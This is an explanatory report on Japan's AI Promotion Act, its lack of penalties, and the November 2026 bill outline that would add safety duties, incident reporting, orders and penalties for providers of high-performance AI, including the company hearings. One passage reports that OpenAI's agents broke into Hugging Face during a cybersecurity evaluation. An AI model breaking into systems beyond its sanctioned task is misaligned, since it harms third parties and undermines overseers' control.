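# Japan's plan to add penalties to its AI Promotion Act (November 2026)

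## What does Japan's AI Promotion Act require today?

On 27 November 2026 a Japanese government panel presented the outline of a bill that would add penalties to the country's AI law. Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) reports that the government wants to finish the bill early and submit it to the Diet, Japan's parliament. IT之家's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), citing the Kyodo news agency, reports that providers of high-performance AI, meaning AI capable enough to play a central part in causing grave harm, would have to take safety measures and report serious incidents or face penalties.

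The AI Promotion Act, which the bill would amend, is only a year and a half old. The cabinet sent it to the Diet on 28 February 2025 and the Diet passed it on 28 May, according to *日本の AI 法制* (2026), a newsletter on Japan's AI legislation by the law firm network One Asia Lawyers. The government promulgated it on 4 June and brought most of it into force the same day. The Cabinet Office's page about the Act, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）*, gives 1 September 2025 as the date it came fully into force.

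The government's English translation, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (Japanese Law Translation, 2025), has 28 articles and a few supplementary provisions. Most of them concern the state: they set out principles, require ministries to support research, computing facilities and training, and create a body to coordinate the work. Japanese lawyers call this type of statute a basic law. By One Asia Lawyers' count, only Article 7 in substance governs how companies behave, and no article imposes a penalty.

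Hard law consists of duties that the state can enforce, while soft law is guidance without legal force. The AI Promotion Act is a statute, so it is hard law in form, but for companies it works much more like soft law.

### Who runs AI policy under the Act

The Act places an AI Strategy Headquarters inside the cabinet. The prime minister chairs it, the chief cabinet secretary and the minister for AI strategy are deputies, and every other minister is a member. The Cabinet Office, the ministry that coordinates policy across the government, does the administrative work.

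The Headquarters' main product is the AI basic plan, which sets the government's AI policies. The prime minister takes the Headquarters' draft to the cabinet for a decision, and the government must then publish the plan. The cabinet adopted the first plan on 23 December 2025 and the second on 14 July 2026, and it intends to revise the plan every year for now. According to One Asia Lawyers, the cabinet promised in the second plan to use its powers of inquiry under the Act more nimbly and to keep the Act under "active and constant" review.

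An expert panel that the Act does not mention advises on all this. The panel had met six times by late June 2026. Under it, a seven-member Cabinet Office working group has been reviewing the Act since 28 October 2026.

Article 13 also requires the state to issue guidelines that follow the intent of international norms. These norms come chiefly from the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries began in 2023 under Japan's presidency and which produced guiding principles for everyone involved in AI and a code of conduct for developers of advanced systems. Both are voluntary. In *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（仮称） 内閣法制局御説明資料* (2025), article-by-article notes on the draft law from January 2025, Cabinet Office officials told the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, the government's in-house legal examiner, that these norms do not require states to compel anyone, so non-binding guidelines would satisfy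 them.

On 19 December 2025, the Headquarters adopted its guidelines, which are not legally binding. In them, it asks companies, among other things, to involve senior management in monitoring AI risks, to assess how criminals might abuse their systems, and to work on techniques such as watermarks that identify AI-generated material.

### What happens when a company refuses

Article 7 applies to anyone who develops or provides products or services that use AI, and to anyone who uses AI in business. These companies need only "endeavor" to become more efficient and create new industries through AI, but they "must cooperate" with national and local government measures. Under Articles 6 and 8, universities and ordinary citizens need only endeavor to cooperate. In the January 2025 notes, officials justified the firmer wording for businesses on the grounds that they stand between research and society,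 and so affect whether AI reaches people.

The Act does not mention foreign companies, but the responsible minister told the lower house on 8 April 2025 that it covers them if they direct their business at people or companies in Japan. The December guidelines include a note to the same effect.

Article 16 requires the state to collect information on how people develop and use AI in Japan and abroad. The state must also analyse cases in which developing or using AI for a wrongful purpose or by an inappropriate method has infringed citizens' rights and interests, and consider countermeasures. Based on the results, it must give guidance, advice and information to companies and others, or take "other necessary measures". As One Asia Lawyers stress, the verb in the Japanese text makes these actions mandatory.

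The officials who drafted that last phrase meant it more narrowly than it sounds. They had questionnaires in mind for gathering information. For the follow-up, they listed public warnings about cases that might infringe people's rights, new policies to promote AI, and a review of existing rules, none of which forces a company to do anything.

If criminals used a chatbot to write malicious software and its developer refused to give the Cabinet Office the results of its safety tests, the developer would arguably breach Article 7. The breach would be open to dispute because the article refers only to cooperation with "measures" and sets no procedure for a request, no deadline and no list of what a company must hand over. The Cabinet Office could not compel the developer to provide the documents, enter its premises or fine it. Under Article 16, it could still study the case from other sources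 and send the developer advice, and it could warn the public if the developer ignored that advice. Press reports cited by One Asia Lawyers suggest that the government has also considered naming companies in some cases. That could hurt a firm that depends on its reputation, but the Act contains no provision on naming.

The AI Promotion Act does not give officials three further powers that regulators have under stronger statutes: report collection, recommendations and orders. Report collection lets officials require a company to hand over information. A recommendation formally requests that a company take a particular measure; it does not bind the company, but it puts the state's position on record. An order is binding, and the state can punish a company that breaches it. Article 25 separately lets the Headquarters request materials and explanations from ministries, local governments and public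 corporations. It may only "ask for" cooperation from anyone else, and only when it finds this particularly necessary. The drafters had hearings with outside experts in mind.

The remaining provision is the review clause, Article 2 of the supplementary provisions. It requires the government to review how the Act is working, in light of international trends and social and economic change, and to take "required measures" if it finds them necessary. The clause gives officials no power over the developer in the example, but one or more refusals can become a political reason to change the law. In the January 2025 notes, the officials had described a narrower clause, under which the government would reconsider its rules once previously unseen risks had emerged or were about to. The enacted clause has neither that condition nor a deadline for review, so the government was free to begin a review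 barely a year after the Act came fully into force.

### Why the Diet passed a law without penalties

In February 2024, before the Act existed, a group of volunteers around the ruling Liberal Democratic Party proposed binding rules for developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The government did not adopt the proposal. Three of the people who wrote it now sit on the working group that is reviewing the Act.

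In July 2024 the government set up a study group under its AI Strategy Council to consider, among other things, whether Japan needed an AI law. The group heard fifteen outside witnesses, including Google, Meta and Microsoft's Japanese subsidiary, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The study group's deputy chair was the head of Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI), a public body founded in February 2024 that works on methods and standards for evaluating AI safety. After public comments, the council and the study group published their interim report, AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会's *中間とりまとめ* (2025), on 4 February 2025. The Act largely follows this report.

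The study group described a trade-off between penalties and guidelines. Rules backed by penalties are more likely to work because a public body can compel companies to comply, but they can also hold back the field they regulate. Because a rule that restricts people's rights has to be clear, lawmakers need time to settle its scope, and the rule is hard to adjust afterwards. Guidelines can adapt quickly to changes in the technology and do less damage to innovation, but they rely on companies' goodwill.

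The group identified a middle course between the two, which the Diet took. It argued that writing companies' responsibilities into a statute disciplines firms at home and abroad to some extent, even if those that fall short face no consequences. It also argued that the law should impose regulation only where voluntary effort could not be expected to be enough.

This was an assumption about how companies behave, and the group had little evidence for it. It noted that Japanese companies are generally thought to take compliance seriously, but used this mainly to argue against strict rules, which might lead anxious firms to hold back research and new products more than the rules required. Most of the generative AI used in Japan also comes from foreign providers, as the group had pointed out a few pages earlier, and we can't infer much about how those providers will behave from the habits of Japanese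 firms.

The second reason for a light statute was that existing law already dealt with many of the risks from AI. A long chart in the interim report matches risks with the relevant laws, such as copyright law for imitated characters, the criminal code for fraud and computer viruses, and vehicle and product liability law for a self-driving car that malfunctions. The group also listed real cases that Japanese criminal law covered: someone put celebrities' faces on performers in sexual videos, someone used generative AI to create a computer virus, and someone invented a female character with AI to swindle people out of money.

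However, these cases all concern people who misused an AI system, not the company that built it. The chart also lists "none" under existing laws for one risk, that humans lose control of artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. According to IT之家's summary of the Kyodo report, one stated aim of the bill outlined in November 2026 is to prevent AI from running out of control.

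The group recognized the dangers of using AI in cyberattacks and in developing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and left further measures to the ministries responsible for national security. It relied on the ministries that already regulate each industry to handle threats to life and essential services. It wrote that if new risks appeared that existing rules could not handle, the government should consider changing those rules or making new ones.

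Another fear was that Japan would fall behind in AI. According to the interim report, only 9.1 percent of individuals in Japan used generative AI, compared with 56.3 percent in China, 46.3 percent in the United States and 34.6 percent in Germany. Among companies, the share was 46.8 percent in Japan and about 84 percent in both China and the United States. The government's declared goal was to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, and heavy regulation seemed a poor way to achieve that.

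Those numbers show that Japan lagged, but they are not evidence that rules would make it lag further. In the January 2025 notes, Cabinet Office officials blamed low use partly on worries about copyright and other risks, and partly on poor understanding of what AI is good for. They cited a poll in which about 80 percent of people who had used AI were more hopeful than anxious about its spread, while about 70 percent of those who had not were more anxious than hopeful. If distrust keeps people away, credible safeguards might persuade them to use AI. The officials reached a similar conclusion, which is part of the reason Japan has an AI law.

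Public opinion was not an obstacle to a stronger law. In an international survey quoted in the interim report, 77 percent of Japanese respondents thought AI needed regulation. Only 13 percent thought current rules were enough to make its use safe, the lowest figure among the seventeen countries surveyed. In another survey about what people wanted from the government, respondents most often chose tougher legal measures against the abuse of AI and AI-related crime. As the report presents them, neither survey included a question about fining developers, which people could oppose while supporting regulation in general.

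AI rules were also changing abroad. The European Union's AI Act, with binding duties and heavy fines, had entered into force in August 2024. On 20 January 2025, two weeks before the study group finished, the new US administration revoked the previous president's order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to report to the government. A Japanese law close to the European one would have moved Japan away from the approach of the United States, its main ally and the source of most of the AI its people use.

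Committees in both houses of the Diet attached non-binding resolutions to the bill. The lower house's cabinet committee asked the government to protect trade secrets during inquiries and not to burden companies with excessive demands for information. But it also asked the government to consider regulatory measures, stricter for greater risks, if new dangers emerged that existing laws and guidelines could not handle. The upper house's committee adopted matching language on both points on 27 May 2025, the day before the Act passed.

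## Why did the government decide that voluntary cooperation was not enough?

When the Diet passed the AI Promotion Act, it expected companies to help the government without any threat of punishment. *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that the working group gave two reasons in its draft outline of 18 November 2026 for no longer relying on voluntary cooperation alone. First, some companies had not cooperated with government inquiries under Article 16 of the Act, which covers information gathering. Second, concern had grown since 2026 that people would use AI in cyberattacks or CBRNE terrorism (attacks with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons), or that AI would behave unexpectedly and cause serious harm. The group also pointed out that California and the European Union already impose duties on companies that develop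 or provide AI.

In a very short passage about refusals, the working group wrote that officials had failed to get cooperation from some companies. It did not identify the companies or the inquiries. On 11 November Kyodo reported, according to IT之家, that the government wanted to be able to deal with "malicious" companies that refuse to discuss problems. The sentences that 日本時事新聞 quotes from the draft outline do not describe any company as malicious, and a company can decline a voluntary request for ordinary reasons, such as protecting trade secrets.

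### What the government has learned from its inquiries

The Cabinet Office started its first two studies under Article 16 before the AI Strategy Headquarters began work. The studies covered sexual deepfakes, which are fabricated images or videos of real people, and the use of AI in hiring and staff appraisal. The Cabinet Office presented the results in *ＡＩ法に基づく調査研究等について* (2025).

For the deepfake study, officials looked at about 50 web apps that reportedly could produce sexual deepfakes. Only a few still could, because cloud companies had suspended the others, or told their developers to switch off the function, for breaking the companies' terms of use. The remaining apps easily produced realistic pictures. Officials also found at least 10,000 downloadable programs for making images and video, some of which could produce sexual deepfakes. These programs take more skill to install, but instructions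 were circulating online, and officials concluded that even junior high school pupils could install them. A nonprofit that supports victims told officials that the targets were shifting from celebrities to ordinary people. It had also learned of more cases in March and April, presumably because people were misusing pictures from graduation albums.

Officials could learn much of this without asking AI developers for anything, by checking which apps worked and counting news reports. They had less success with the closed online groups where people share most of the images, and they admitted that they had probably not seen the full extent of the problem.

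In the hiring study, officials interviewed several leading developers of personnel software and several companies that use it. The developers described various measures to keep their systems fair and transparent, and the users said that a human made the final decision. Officials found no major problems, but they noted that many companies were launching AI interview systems and that some of these companies might not have paid enough attention to fairness. Careful companies are more likely to take part in a voluntary inquiry, so the result is weak evidence about the newer suppliers. Japanese employers also still made limited use of AI in this area. In an OECD survey that the Cabinet Office cited, the rate of AI use in staff appraisal was 11 percent in Japan, compared with 36 percent in the EU and 90 percent in the United States.

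The government has also approached individual companies about their products. In 2025 it asked OpenAI to improve its video generator, Sora, after people used it to make videos that closely resembled Japanese anime. Bernama's *Japan Calls on X to Take Measures Against AI-Generated Sexualised Images* (2026), a Kyodo report, mentions the request but not how OpenAI responded.

The main subject of that report was Grok, the AI tool on Elon Musk's social network X. In early 2026, people were using Grok to turn photographs of real people, including minors, into sexualized images. The Cabinet Office asked X to take countermeasures and report its plan. If nothing improved, the government might issue guidance under the AI Promotion Act. Officials also sent written questions about how X prevents AI images from violating people's privacy and likeness rights, according to Invezz's *X faces fresh Japan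 scrutiny as Grok deepfake concerns spread worldwide* (2026).

On 16 January Kimi Onoda, then minister for AI strategy, said that X had not yet responded. She promised to examine every option promptly, "including legal measures", if the situation did not improve, as Kaneko (2026) reported in *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images*. Two days earlier xAI, the Musk company behind Grok, had announced that it had stopped users from editing images of real people in revealing clothing. It had also blocked people from generating such images where they are illegal, but did not name the places.

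Japan therefore got an announcement of a change to Grok before it got an answer to its request. Its request probably had little to do with the change, since Britain and Canada were pursuing their own investigations and Malaysia and Indonesia had temporarily blocked Grok. The announcement also left unclear whether the location block applied in Japan, so the government still needed a reply to find out.

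No source identifies X, OpenAI or any other company as one of those that refused, so this episode should not be treated as the refusal that the working group had in mind. X's silence on 16 January may only have meant that it was slow to respond. Kyodo's report also does not mention Article 16, although guidance is one of the steps in that provision.

### Where Article 16 stops

The working group discussed the weaknesses of Article 16 at its first meeting, on 28 October 2026. According to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026), one speaker, whom the official summary does not name, said that voluntary information-gathering works in some places but not others, and that it may be time to require certain disclosures by law.

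In a review, Shuo Wang of Tsinghua University and Hiromi Yokoyama of the University of Tokyo argue that voluntary guidelines can restrain companies in practice because of how Japanese ministries and companies deal with each other, according to KeAi Publishing's *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it*. Ministries have long steered companies through non-binding recommendations, companies care about compliance and their reputation, and the two sides coordinate closely through organized business.

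This would also explain why voluntary cooperation fails elsewhere. An American AI developer with most of its staff and customers outside Japan has less reason to answer a ministry's questions than a Japanese manufacturer that will need the ministry's goodwill next year. This is an inference from the review, and the working group has not said whether the companies that refused were foreign.

Wang and Yokoyama add that voluntary compliance protects poorly against rare, high-impact events. They also worry that a statute built around promoting AI could make later regulation harder. So far, the government has moved faster than one would expect from that second warning.

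A speaker at the October meeting also said that Article 16 applies only once someone's rights have been infringed, and asked whether the state could demand a report when there is only a risk of infringement. Suppose a developer's own tests show that a new model can plan an attack on a power grid. Nobody has been harmed yet, so the state has no case to analyse, and by the time it does, the information may no longer be of much use.

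The objection is slightly overstated, because the state can ask questions before anyone is hurt. Article 16 also covers general trends in AI, and the hiring study went ahead although officials found no major problem. But at that stage the state has no clear basis for asking a particular company about a particular danger.

Another remark was that Japan's industry laws mostly regulate activities close to the point of use, such as driving a car or treating a patient, so no rules cover the stage when a company builds a model and experiments with it. The 2025 study group had relied heavily on these laws when it argued for a light statute. In the first draft, presented on 11 November, officials accepted that existing laws do not cover companies that provide AI as a service.

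### How concern grew during 2026

As late as the summer, the government and the ruling party were looking mainly for ways to work with AI developers. *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (自由民主党, 2026), a policy paper dated 19 May from the Liberal Democratic Party's AI subcommittee, argued that regulation alone cannot make AI safe. It called for combining rules with technical controls, such as model evaluations and audits, and with better understanding among users. It described the AI Promotion Act as a starting point.

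In June the government released a draft of its second AI basic plan, only about six months after adopting the first. Officials warned of a growing risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks, with advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, which draws on a Jiji Press report. They proposed working more closely with foreign government agencies and AI developers.

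The final July text, in the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), is more specific about the danger from agentic AI, meaning systems that make a plan, carry it out, check the results and revise the plan with little human direction. The government worried that such a system could find software weaknesses by itself, work out how to exploit them, then run the attack and adjust it along the way. Human attackers must do each step themselves or pay someone else to, which limits how many targets one group can handle.

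But in the same plan, the government also urged organizations to use highly capable AI to find and fix their own vulnerabilities faster. A model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the people who maintain the software. This helps explain why the working group, while proposing new duties, wrote in the draft outline that it would not be appropriate to regulate the development or use of AI as such.

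The plan contains little about actual disasters. When the government described events of the previous six months, it mentioned cases that may have involved portrait rights, unauthorized use of voice recordings, and copyright, which are the kind of harm Article 16 already covers. It cited no event involving the kind of harm the new bill addresses, and referred only to concerns that agentic AI might carry out cyberattacks. The working group's founding document also refers to growing concern that misuse or unexpected behavior of high-performance AI could gravely endanger people's lives.

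The concern may still be valid, since governments regulate nuclear plants without waiting for a meltdown. But the case for the bill rests on judgments about what AI can do, and the official Japanese documents contain little that would persuade someone who doubts those judgments.

The government could cite an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation.

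The break-in was both a cyberattack and a case of AI behaving unexpectedly, two of the working group's worries. It also happened during testing, a stage that one speaker in October said had no rules.

However, 日本時事新聞 does not mention Hugging Face in its reports on the first draft and the draft outline. Kyodo's report of 11 November, as relayed by IT之家, refers to AI cyberattacks and loss of control only in general terms. IT之家's later summary of Kyodo's report on the November outline also describes the aim generally, as countering threats such as AI that does not behave as people expect. Officials must have known about the break-in, since the working group began its review three months after it, but a direct link to the bill is speculation.

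By the autumn, senior politicians had committed to a review. Akihisa Shiozaki, a state minister at the Cabinet Office, opened the October meeting by promising to re-examine AI legislation as a whole, including the Act. Shiozaki said that simply debating whether to tighten or loosen regulation could no longer deal with the problem, a view close to what the Liberal Democratic Party had written in May. On 9 November Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told an international AI security conference hosted by the French government that Japan would review the Act and related systems. Two days later the working group saw a first draft that included orders and penalties for breaching them.

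### Would a clearer duty to answer have been enough?

The refusals show that the government can't always get information by asking, but they don't show that it needs to punish anyone. Suppose a developer doesn't answer the Cabinet Office's questions about a dangerous model. Its lawyers may have concluded that it has no obligation to reply, in which case a precise duty with a deadline should be enough if the company wants to obey the law. It may fear that its trade secrets will leak, and strict confidentiality rules would help with that. Or it may have decided to ignore the state because it will face no consequences, and only then is a penalty needed. The working group has not explained why companies refused, so outsiders can't tell which of these remedies fits.

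The existing law doesn't settle the matter either. The companies that refused had a duty to cooperate under Article 7, but that duty was vague and ignoring it had no consequences. Either defect could explain their refusal.

A small case in the Cabinet Office's hiring study supports the view that companies will talk once a formal procedure exists. During collective bargaining, a labour union asked an employer to disclose how it planned to use AI in staff appraisals. The union then took the dispute to Tokyo's labour relations commission, a public body that can order employers to remedy unfair practices. The two sides settled in 2024, without a fine, after the employer agreed to disclose information appropriately and explained that humans make the final assessment. However, one settlement with one employer in Japan is weak evidence of how a developer in San Francisco would respond.

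However, a clear legal duty does not guarantee compliance. Japan's Information Distribution Platform Act, a stricter law, requires certain online platforms to publish specified information. On 24 July 2026 the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications announced, in *Recommendations, etc. Concerning Violations of the Publication Obligations Stipulated in Article 28* (2026), that it had acted against five entities, including Google and X, for breaching this duty. The duty was specific, and large companies with many lawyers still failed to meet it. But the ministry could issue formal recommendations and use its power of report collection, and it did both. The Cabinet Office can do neither under the AI Promotion Act.

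The best argument for penalties is that they would help the government get information quickly. In the draft outline, the working group called it "indispensable" for the government to be able to do this when AI has caused grave harm or may be about to. Officials could wait a few months for a reluctant company in the deepfake and hiring studies, but during a cyberattack on hospitals they may need to know within hours which model the attackers are using and whether the developer can cut off their access. A company that fears blame for the attack also has a strong reason to delay. If it already knows that it can be penalized for delaying, it has a reason to answer promptly, whereas without a penalty the government can only complain afterwards.

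The two reasons in the draft outline depend on each other. A few unexplained refusals in inquiries of unknown importance would be weak grounds for adding penalties, but they matter much more if the next refusal could come during an emergency. The danger of cyberattacks would not by itself justify forcing companies to answer if every company had answered willingly.

The government still supports voluntary rules in some areas. On 18 August 2026, ten weeks before the working group first met, an expert panel approved a set of basic principles on generative AI and copyright that has neither legal force nor penalties. The Japanese Communist Party's newspaper, しんぶん赤旗, described the principles in *生成ＡＩ規制骨抜き* (2026). The government planned to apply them to companies in Japan and abroad from the autumn.

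A company that accepts the principles agrees to publish an outline of how it trains its models and what data it uses. It should describe the programs it uses to collect material from the internet, and avoid taking data from pirate sites. If an author or musician is preparing legal action and provides a link to their work, the company should tell them whether the work is in its training data. Under certain conditions, it should also answer users who ask where an AI-generated text or picture came from. The principles state that nobody will force companies to disclose sensitive information.

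The system relies on publicity instead of penalties. Companies "comply or explain", meaning they either follow each principle or say why they don't. They post their acceptance on their own websites and notify the government, which publishes a list of those that have accepted.

しんぶん赤旗 called the scheme a toothless regulation that strongly reflects what the companies wanted and leaves rights holders behind. The paper belongs to an opposition party, so it could be expected to dislike the scheme, but its criticism resembles what the working group would soon write about Article 16. Comply-or-explain puts pressure on companies that have signed up, but a company that never signs up doesn't have to explain anything.

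There is still a reasonable case for treating copyright differently. An author who suspects that a company has copied a novel can sue, and damages can make up for much of the loss if the author wins, whereas no payment could undo an attack with a biological weapon. But the author first has to find out whether the novel is in the training data, and a company that has not accepted the principles can ignore a letter asking about it.

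## How was the proposal drafted, and what did AI companies ask for?

The working group first met on 28 October 2026, and the government had an outline of a bill thirty days later. The study group behind the original Act took more than six months to produce its report. This time officials only had to amend an existing law, and the prime minister had promised a review months before the working group met.

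### Who asked for the review

The review of the AI Promotion Act goes back at least to the summer. On 10 July, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told the AI Strategy Headquarters that the government would carry out a "proactive" review of the Act and related systems and strengthen AISI (Prime Minister's Office, *人工知能戦略本部*, 2026). She said the aim was for the government to be able to evaluate high-performance AI. The statement did not mention penalties. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) traces the review to October, when the chief cabinet secretary called for a fresh look at AI-related law because of the risks from high-performance models. Official records confirm an October call.

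On 20 October the cabinet decided to create a council of ministers on AI and digital reform to replace a similar one from 2023, 日本時事新聞 reported. Its two chairs are the chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, and the minister for AI and digital reform. The council first met two days later, for half an hour. At the end, Kihara asked the digital minister, Toshiharu Furukawa, who is also responsible for AI strategy, to press ahead with the review of the Act and related laws and to strengthen AISI further. The Prime Minister's Office's *ＡＩ・デジタル改革推進会議* (2026) contains Kihara's full remarks, which do not mention penalties either.

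On the same day, the newspaper Yomiuri reported that the government was considering criminal or administrative fines for AI companies. Jeong Seung-pil's *日, 변호사·세무사 업무 AI 도입 규제 완화 제도 정비 추진* (2026), written for the Korean news site iNews24, relays the details. A company could be fined if it neglected measures to prevent cyberattacks, ignored a government investigation or disobeyed an order to correct a problem.

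If the Yomiuri report was right, ministers or officials were already considering penalties six days before the working group first met. The plan it described was also harsher than the one the group later endorsed, because neglecting safety measures would have been enough for a fine.

The council mainly aimed to get Japan to use more AI. It wants, for example, to let AI do some of the work that only licensed lawyers and tax accountants may do now. Nine outside experts spoke at its first meeting and asked for clarity about contracts made by AI agents, money to help local governments adopt AI, and a clearly designated lead body for regulation, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI改革会議の初会合議事録、有識者9人の発言判明 AIエージェントの契約や自治体の費用負担* (2026). The penalties are therefore a small restrictive part of a large programme to promote AI. In the draft outline, the working group likewise wrote that Japan did not need to change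 its basic policy of encouraging AI research and use.

### Who sits on the working group

The expert panel that advises the AI Strategy Headquarters discussed its new working groups on 26 October. One of them was to discuss amending the Act, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026). That group met two days later.

Joji Shishido, a law professor at the University of Tokyo, chairs the group. The other members are:

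- Naoto Ikegai, a law professor at Hitotsubashi University
- Naoaki Okazaki, a computer scientist at the Institute of Science Tokyo
- Jun Okada, a lawyer
- Keiji Tonomura, a lawyer
- Yosuke Okada, chief executive of the AI company ABEJA
- Miho Naganuma, who leads a group on international strategy at Keidanren, Japan's largest business federation

Most of them know the Act well. Ikegai, Tonomura and Naganuma belonged to the study group whose report led to it, and Jun Okada belonged to the council above that group, according to the member lists in AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025). Tonomura, Jun Okada and Ikegai are also the three members who helped write the February 2024 proposal for binding rules on frontier models, *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案*.

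Business is also well represented. Naganuma represents a federation of large companies and, at least in early 2025, worked for one of them, the electronics maker NEC. ABEJA might have to follow the new rules, depending on which companies the government decides to cover. No member represents consumers, whereas the earlier study group included someone from an association of consumer advisers.

### From the first meeting to the draft outline

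At the October meeting, members complained about the limits of Article 16 but also worried about regulating too much. The official summary records a warning against using AI law to address every risk when privacy and industry laws already cover many of them. Companies might also become too cautious if they could not tell whether the rules applied to them. And if Japan could not enforce its rules against foreign companies, only domestic ones would bear the burden.

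日本時事新聞 reported that some suggestions went further than anything in the later drafts. Members raised the possibility of emergency orders when public safety was at stake, and of punishing companies directly for their conduct. They also asked what the state could do about an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, if its developer was unknown.

On 10 November, Furukawa told reporters about Takaichi's statement of the previous day and said the working group would carry out the review.

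On 11 November Cabinet Office officials, who act as the group's secretariat, presented the first draft. They proposed new legal duties only for AI above a certain level of capability, and only for certain risks. Existing laws and guidelines would deal with everything else. The amended law would contain four items:

1. a duty on the companies concerned to take safety measures against those risks
2. reports from companies, so that the state can gather information about the risks
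3. a power for the state to recommend measures to a company
4. a power to issue orders where necessary, with penalties for breaching them

The group held its third meeting, on 18 November, by circulating the five-item draft outline instead of gathering. The fifth item was a larger role for AISI, which Takaichi had promised in July. The group also split the item on reporting in two. Companies would have to report serious harm when it happened, and the state would have the power to demand reports.

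The first draft applied penalties to breaches of orders, and in the draft outline the group extended them to breaches of the reporting duty. The complaint about Article 16 was that companies could simply refuse to answer questions. Under the outline, a company could face a penalty for refusing, whereas under the first draft the state would apparently have had to issue an order first.

In another respect, the group was more cautious than the Yomiuri report had suggested. It rejected direct penalties for what companies do or fail to do in developing and using AI, and chose indirect penalties, which apply only when a company defies the state. Its five items did not include the emergency orders that members had raised in October. The draft outline left blank the type and size of the penalties, the level of capability that would bring a company under the law, and the date for sending the bill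 to the Diet.

### What the companies wanted

On 11 November, between the October meeting and the draft outline, the group heard from six companies. Three were Japanese: the telecommunications group NTT, the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI, and SB Intuitions, a SoftBank subsidiary that builds Japanese-language models. The other three were Anthropic Japan, Google and OpenAI Japan. The Cabinet Office asked them how they saw the risks of AI, including cyberattacks and CBRNE (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive) terrorism, what they were doing about safety, and what binding or voluntary rules they thought Japan needed.

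Officials presented their four items at the meeting where the companies testified, so the testimony is very unlikely to have shaped the first draft. It could have influenced the draft outline a week later.

Anthropic Japan told the group that voluntary efforts by developers were "insufficient". It supported clear rules and government oversight, but only for developers of the most advanced models. According to 日本時事新聞, the company thought the law should require, among other things, reports of serious incidents and a risk report every six months. It also wanted one model evaluation and one report to be valid in several countries, and suggested that reports under the voluntary Hiroshima AI Process should count towards the legal duty.

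These requests suit Anthropic. Rules for all frontier developers would also bind its competitors, and a single report would save it work because it already has duties in California and the European Union. Still, its view that voluntary efforts fall short has some credibility, because Anthropic would have to obey the rules it requested.

Google warned against a "rigid approach" to frontier AI and asked the group not to impose duties that a company must meet before releasing a model. If Japan required incident reports, Google wanted them to fit with existing reports on cyber incidents and to cover mainly cases that had caused serious harm in Japan. It also wanted safety standards to apply to every provider, regardless of its size, its home country or whether its models were open-weight.

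Google has an obvious reason to oppose duties before release, because they could delay its products. It also has a reasonable argument that nobody can foresee every use of a general-purpose model and that a lengthy check may miss the danger that matters. But once a company has released an open-weight model, it can't take back the copies, so a duty that begins only after release would come too late. Google's proposed limit on incident reports would probably have excluded the July break-in at Hugging Face, unless it had caused serious harm in Japan, even though Japanese officials could have learned a good deal from it about what AI agents can do.

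SB Intuitions was more concerned about who would have to follow the rules than about whether there should be any. It argued that if the rules did not cover services provided from abroad or from foreign servers, companies taking precautions in Japan would carry an unfair share of the burden. It therefore asked for rules that apply in the same way wherever the provider is. It also wanted the state to request only the information it needs and to avoid excessive demands for trade secrets. SB Intuitions competes with larger American developers and would gain from strict enforcement against them, but members of the working group had raised the same concern about foreign providers two weeks earlier.

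The table compares the published requests with the draft outline of 18 November.

| Company | Request | Treatment in the draft outline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Japan | Binding rules for developers of the most advanced models only | Largely accepted: duties only for providers of high-performance AI |
| Anthropic Japan | Reports of serious incidents | Accepted |
| Anthropic Japan | A risk report every six months | Not among the five items |
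| Anthropic Japan | One evaluation and one report valid in several countries | A general aim of consistency with foreign rules |
| Google | No duties before release | Not settled |
| Google | Incident reports that fit in with existing ones | Accepted as an aim: procedures should not duplicate those under other laws |
| Google | Reports mainly on serious harm that has occurred in Japan | Partly accepted: companies report harm that has occurred, but the state should also be able to collect information when harm is likely |
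| Google | The same safety standards for every provider | Partly accepted: foreign providers included, but capability and use in Japan decide who is covered |
| SB Intuitions | Limits on demands for information, with care for trade secrets | Accepted as an aim |
| SB Intuitions | Equal treatment of domestic and foreign providers | Accepted in principle for foreign services used to a certain extent in Japan |

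The companies got much of what they asked for, but this does not prove they caused it. The concern about foreign providers came up in October, and so did the wish for rules clear enough that a company knows whether they apply. The group accepted several requests only as general aims, which officials still have to turn into legal provisions. A promise to respect trade secrets, for example, could become a strict confidentiality rule or a sentence in a guideline.

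Outsiders can't make the comparison for half of the companies. The Cabinet Office withheld the papers submitted by Sakana AI and OpenAI Japan. It published NTT's, but 日本時事新聞 could not extract the text from the file format. The lack of OpenAI's paper is the most serious gap, because *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*, the Jiji Press report, names OpenAI as one of the two companies that the government apparently has in mind. OpenAI may have had good reasons for confidentiality, such as protecting details of its security. But the public can't tell whether it supported or opposed the duties, or whether the group changed anything to meet its wishes.

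All six witnesses at the hearing were companies that develop AI. No hospitals, power companies or banks appeared, although they would suffer from the cyberattacks the bill is supposed to prevent. No consumer groups or independent safety researchers appeared either.

### The outline of 27 November and the reaction to it

The working group met again on 27 November, and the government presented the outline of the bill. Akihisa Shiozaki, the state minister who had opened the group's first meeting, was among the speakers. As in the draft outline, the state would first recommend a measure, then order it, and punish a company only if it still refused.

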